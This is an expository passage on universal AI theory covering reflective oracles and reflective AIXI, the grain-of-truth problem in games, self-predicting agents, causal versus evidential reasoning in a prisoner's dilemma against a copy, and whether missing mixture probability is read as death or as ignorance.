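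In one class of policies, each policy cooperates until some step t or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever an agent believes about which of these policies its opponent has, its best response is also in the class. This is no longer true once the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action.

Adding the missing policies one by one may not help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding a policy to one agent's class changes that agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the other agent's class. Adding it there can cause the same problem again. The class has to be rich enough from the start to contain the optimal agents defined over it. In 2009 Hutter thought that a satisfactory solution would deserve a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award.

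### Reflective AIXI

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve the problem with a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that AIQI also relies on. Each question to the oracle consists of a program, an input and a probability p, and the program may also consult the oracle. The oracle answers 1 if the probability that the program outputs 1 is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

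The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may give either answer.

The oracle also lets a program choose the better of two actions. If their values are V₁ and V₂, the program asks about a second program that outputs 1 with probability

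(V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2

For values of 0.7 and 0.5, this is 0.6. The oracle confirms that it is above 1/2, so the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer randomly, but then either action is optimal.

A program with access to the oracle can therefore act Bayes-optimally over the class of all environments that such programs can compute, including environments that contain other Bayes-optimal agents of the same kind. This Bayes-optimal agent is called reflective AIXI.

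Leike and colleagues also prove that a program can approximate one such oracle ever more closely. Their proof covers oracles whose programs output zeros and ones, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends it to larger alphabets. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that reflective AIXI is easier to approximate than AIXI is known to be. They see the agent's main limitation as its unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

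An agent whose prior contains a grain of truth can still lose reward through ignorance. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, a game in which two agents repeatedly choose heads or tails. The first agent gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. Neither agent knows the rules at the start.

With suitable dogmatic priors, the first agent repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's sequence, but neither tries anything else. If both agents use Thompson sampling instead, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1.

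### Agents that predict themselves

Another approach is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts.

The forecasts may never become reliable, even when the environment simply returns the agent's last action as its reward. This happens for specially chosen sequences of actions, and nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. As with the copied bits in sequence prediction, rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments.

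*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a broader theory in which each agent assigns probabilities to whole universes that include the agent itself. The paper proves that a Reflective Universal Inductor exists. This predictor can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor, and it offers an alternative to reflective oracles.

An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, with these rewards:

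| Agent's choice | Reward if the copy cooperates | Reward if the copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.2 |

Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the copy does. But if the copy is certain to make the same choice, the agent gets 0.6 by cooperating and 0.2 by defecting. If the copy makes the same choice with probability q, cooperating has the higher expected reward when 0.6q > 0.2q + (1 − q), or q is above about 0.71.

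This makes it less clear what ideal behaviour is. The informed agent AIμ treats the other player's policy as a fixed part of its environment, so it defects, and two such agents get only 0.2 each. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, supports this choice. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it is evidence for, and recommends cooperating with the copy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* favours evidential reasoning for agents that are part of their world. If that is right, even an agent that behaves exactly like AIμ can fall short of the ideal.

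### Missing probability as death or ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of the probability that AIXI's mixture loses when programs stop producing output.

On the first interpretation, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies and gets no further reward. On the second, it represents ignorance, because some hypotheses no longer predict anything. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that assumes the worst of these distributions.

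The choice can reverse which action is better. In their example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the output has a 1/2 probability of stopping before the reward arrives. The steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Policy | Value if stopping means death | Worst-case value if stopping means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

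If we treat the end of the output as death, the second policy receives its reward of 2 with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on, so its value is 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. If we treat it as ignorance, the reward is still at least 1 at every step, because 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. The policy's value is then at least 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, where the 1/3 is the expected additional reward before the output stops.

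The two interpretations give the same values if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does. AIXI's rewards are usually defined this way.

The two interpretations also differ if rewards can be negative. If every reward lies between −1 and 0, death is at least as good as any continuation, so an agent that interprets missing probability as death may seek it. An agent that interprets missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst expects −1 at every later step, so it has a reason to avoid missing probability.

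How the missing probability is interpreted also affects what counts as a loss from ignorance. If the true environment can end the agent's life, an informed agent faces that danger too. But if the missing probability only reflects hypotheses that no longer give predictions, an informed agent would know what comes next.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the agent's actual chance of death, and they acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Another option is to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, as Solomonoff did, but Wyeth and Hutter say there seems to be no canonical way to redistribute what is missing.
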